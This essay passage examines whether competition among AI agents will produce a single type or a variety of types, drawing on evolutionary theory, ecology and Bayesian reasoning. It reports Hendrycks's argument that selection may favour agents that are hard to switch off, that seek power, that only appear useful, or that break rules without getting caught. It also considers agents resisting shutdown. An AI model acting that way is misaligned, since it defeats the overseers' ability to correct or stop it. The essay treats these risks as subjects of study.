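The prediction of uniformity mostly stops applying far behind the frontier. The 1998 paper predicts that very few settlers will stay there. The 2008 chapter adds that even a few could fill the region, and that they could hold it because conquering a settled star system takes far more resources than defending one. Their way of life might be almost arbitrary and could last a very long time.

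### Natural selection among AI agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to AI using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these requires genes or sexual reproduction. A new AI model can resemble an old one because its developer reused the old one's code, data or training environment.

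Hendrycks suggests several traits that separate AI lineages might all acquire. Useful agents will spread, but so will agents that only seem useful. Agents that are hard to switch off will tend to last longer, and agents with more power can do more to promote their own use. Rules could also become weaker, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and so may make more money for its owner. Hendrycks calls the overall tendency selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

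But Hendrycks expects more than one type of agent. Armies, companies and private users want different things, and a group of specialists may do better than a group of identical generalists, just as an army of soldiers, nurses and technicians would probably beat one of only soldiers. On this account, agents would share a few dispositions but differ in their skills and jobs.

Researchers disagree about how soon such selection could begin. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer a critic who agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. This argument supports preparing for the danger but provides no evidence that it is near.

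### Why different types might survive

Competition doesn't always leave one winner. *Species coexistence in a changing world* describes how ecologists explain coexistence by comparing two kinds of difference between species. Fitness differences, meaning differences in overall competitive ability, help one species exclude the others. Niche differences hold back a species that becomes very common and protect one that becomes rare. Species can coexist when their niche differences outweigh their fitness differences.

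Suppose two types of AI agent do both mining and medical work, and one is 10% more productive at both. If agents can copy themselves freely, the more productive type will probably take over. If instead one type is better at mining and the other at medicine, each can keep one of the markets. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarizes the view of Conway Morris, a strong believer in predictable evolution, as a finite number of engineering solutions for a finite number of niches. Even this view implies some variety as long as the niches differ.

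This argument is weaker for AI than for animals, because one AI system may be able to fill many niches. One foundation model can already underlie many different products, whereas a shark can't fill a gazelle's niche. Different jobs will sustain different types of agent only if no single type can do all the jobs about as well as the specialists.

Laws could also create niches. Bostrom proposes taxing the most ruthless kinds of efficiency and subsidizing agents that live worthwhile lives. But a single country that did this would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that separate powers might instead coordinate closely enough to ban practices that nobody wants, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore the competition.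 The settlers behind Hanson's frontier are an example of the second possibility.

### Selection now and selection later

Long-run theories and today's AI industry both involve competition, but they differ in almost every detail of how it works.

| | AI industry today | Long-run competition |
|---|---|---|
| What succeeds | Products that sell and do well in tests | Agents that last, copy themselves or gain resources |
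| Who selects | Developers, buyers and governments | Often nobody: the types that grow fastest become the most common |
| How new types arise | Engineers design, train and copy them | Agents learn, change themselves or combine parts |
| Separate lineages | Few, with much borrowing between them | Unknown |

A trait that customers and developers select against today could be an advantage in long-run competition among agents. Few customers would want an assistant that resisted being switched off, and its developer would probably retrain it. But the same resistance could help an agent that owned its own computers and earned its own income. So if today's models all accept being switched off, that may be better evidence of what customers want than of how agents in general would behave.

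The change from one kind of selection to the other could be gradual. Hendrycks treats a product's market success as already a form of fitness, and points out that an AI system becomes harder to remove once a company relies on it every day.

Competition can also make products alike without eliminating any competitors. After Internet Explorer lost most of its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome, Microsoft moved to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks gives this as an example of evolution outside biology. The two browsers have a common origin because competition led Microsoft to copy its rival instead of finding the same solution independently. Much of the sameness in AI may also have come from copying.

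Assadi accepts that deliberate choice and imitation shape the modern world more than selection does, but gives two reasons why this may not last. First, most people in rich countries can now keep habits that bring no competitive advantage, but they may lose that freedom if population growth eventually catches up with economic growth. Second, technology now changes so quickly that an institution suited to one period may be out of date before it has displaced its rivals, but selection would have more time to act if progress slowed.

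A small advantage can take many generations to have a visible effect. Suppose two types start out equally common, and one gains 1% on the other in each generation. After ten generations it makes up 52% of the population, which would be hard to notice. After 1,000 it makes up more than 99.99%. Large AI models have been through few generations, so we shouldn't expect to see the effects of long-run competition yet, even if the long-run theories are correct. For the same reason, any variety that remains among today's models is weak evidence against those theories.

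Selection also needs new types, and it is unclear where they would come from. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to make copying almost perfect, but thinks new types could still appear as agents learn, grow or combine modules. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems might prevent this by resetting themselves whenever their goals drifted. Competition would then act only on the types that existed at the start. It could still end in uniformity, since a few agents that cared only about growth might outgrow everyone else.

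### Shared facts and shared ancestors

A false belief about the world can harm an agent whatever its goals are. A gardener growing roses and one growing beans both need to know when the last frost will come. Competition should therefore push agents towards similar beliefs about matters that affect them all. A goal is a disadvantage only if pursuing it uses up resources or leads to worse decisions, so different final goals could survive alongside shared beliefs and shared intermediate goals, especially where agents can defend what they own.

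Agents could also come to share goals without converging on a common optimum. Suppose ten of today's models are equally capable, but one spreads because its developer happens to have the most chips. If most future agents descend from that model, they may inherit its arbitrary preferences as well as its skills. Competition would remove preferences that put agents at a disadvantage, but harmless ones could last as long as they were copied accurately. Someone who saw only the surviving agents might wrongly conclude that all successful minds must have those preferences.

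In biology, shared ancestry can make separate populations more likely to evolve the same trait through the same genes, even when selection is strong. *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* (Conte, Arnegard and colleagues, 2012) reviewed cases in which separate populations had evolved the same trait, such as pale colouring or reduced armour. The probability that the same genes were involved was about 0.8 for populations with a recent common ancestor, but only 0.1 to 0.4 for the most distantly related.

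*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* contrasts the finding by Conte and colleagues with Vermeij's conclusion that convergence has probably been common throughout the history of life and does not depend on earlier events. The two findings are compatible because Vermeij studied the adaptations themselves, while Conte and colleagues studied the genes behind them. Future agents might likewise develop the same abilities from many starting points, but resemble each other in detail only if they are related.

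### How much should the evidence change our minds?

We can judge what a similarity is evidence for by comparing how probable it would be under each explanation. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, use this method to examine Darwin's claim that useful similarities provide almost no evidence of common ancestry. In their simplest case, where any common ancestor would be very recent, two species are about 1 ÷ p times as likely to both have a trait if they share an ancestor as if they don't, where p is the probability that a species would have the trait in any case. Common ancestry therefore makes the shared trait only twice as probable if p is 0.5, but 100 times as probable if p is 0.01.

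Useful traits tend to have a high p, so Darwin was often right. One exception is the genetic code, which is useful and shared by nearly all living things, yet Sober and Steel count it as strong evidence of common ancestry. This is likely because many other codes would have worked, so unrelated forms of life would probably not have arrived at the same one. Similarly, two AI models' shared ability to add is little evidence of whether they are related, but if both use the word "serendipity" unusually often, that suggests a common source.

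The same reasoning applies to the long-run question. Consider two simplified hypotheses. On the first, competition drives agents to one type. On the second, it doesn't, and today's models are alike because of shared inputs such as training data. Someone who begins by thinking the two equally likely should, after a new finding, give the first hypothesis a probability of

P₁ ÷ (P₁ + P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the finding under the first and second hypotheses. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates from data.

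| Finding | Probability if competition drives agents to one type | Probability if shared inputs cause the sameness | New probability of the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present models are alike | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Systems of truly separate origin are closely alike | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Systems of truly separate origin are not closely alike | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |

The similarity of present models barely changes the odds, because both hypotheses predict it. Repeated findings of similarity add little, because the studies mostly test the same few model families and so largely repeat one observation. Ten such studies would raise the probability to 76% only if we treated them as independent. A single good test of unrelated systems would be more informative and could move the odds in either direction.

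No existing study has compared systems of truly separate origin, but a few come fairly close. The best evidence for convergence is probably from Edamadaka and colleagues, who found similarities between models that read molecules as text and models that read the positions of atoms. Jha and colleagues translated between text models, but this is weaker evidence because those models had similar training objectives. Vision and language models differ more, but they agree mostly about broad categories. The main evidence against convergence is from Kumar and colleagues, who compared two networks that drew the same skull in very different ways. The networks' learning methods differed more than those of most commercial models, but one network had learned to copy the other's picture.

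All four findings concern how systems represent things, so they bear even less on whether agents will come to want the same things. Suppose the probability of finding closely similar representations in unrelated systems is 0.7 if competition will make agents' goals alike and 0.6 if it won't. The two probabilities are close because agents with different goals still have to understand the same world. Finding such similarity would then raise the probability that goals will converge from 50% to only 54%. Mazeika and colleagues did find similarity in values, in how systems rank outcomes, but overlapping training data could produce it whether or not competition will make goals converge.
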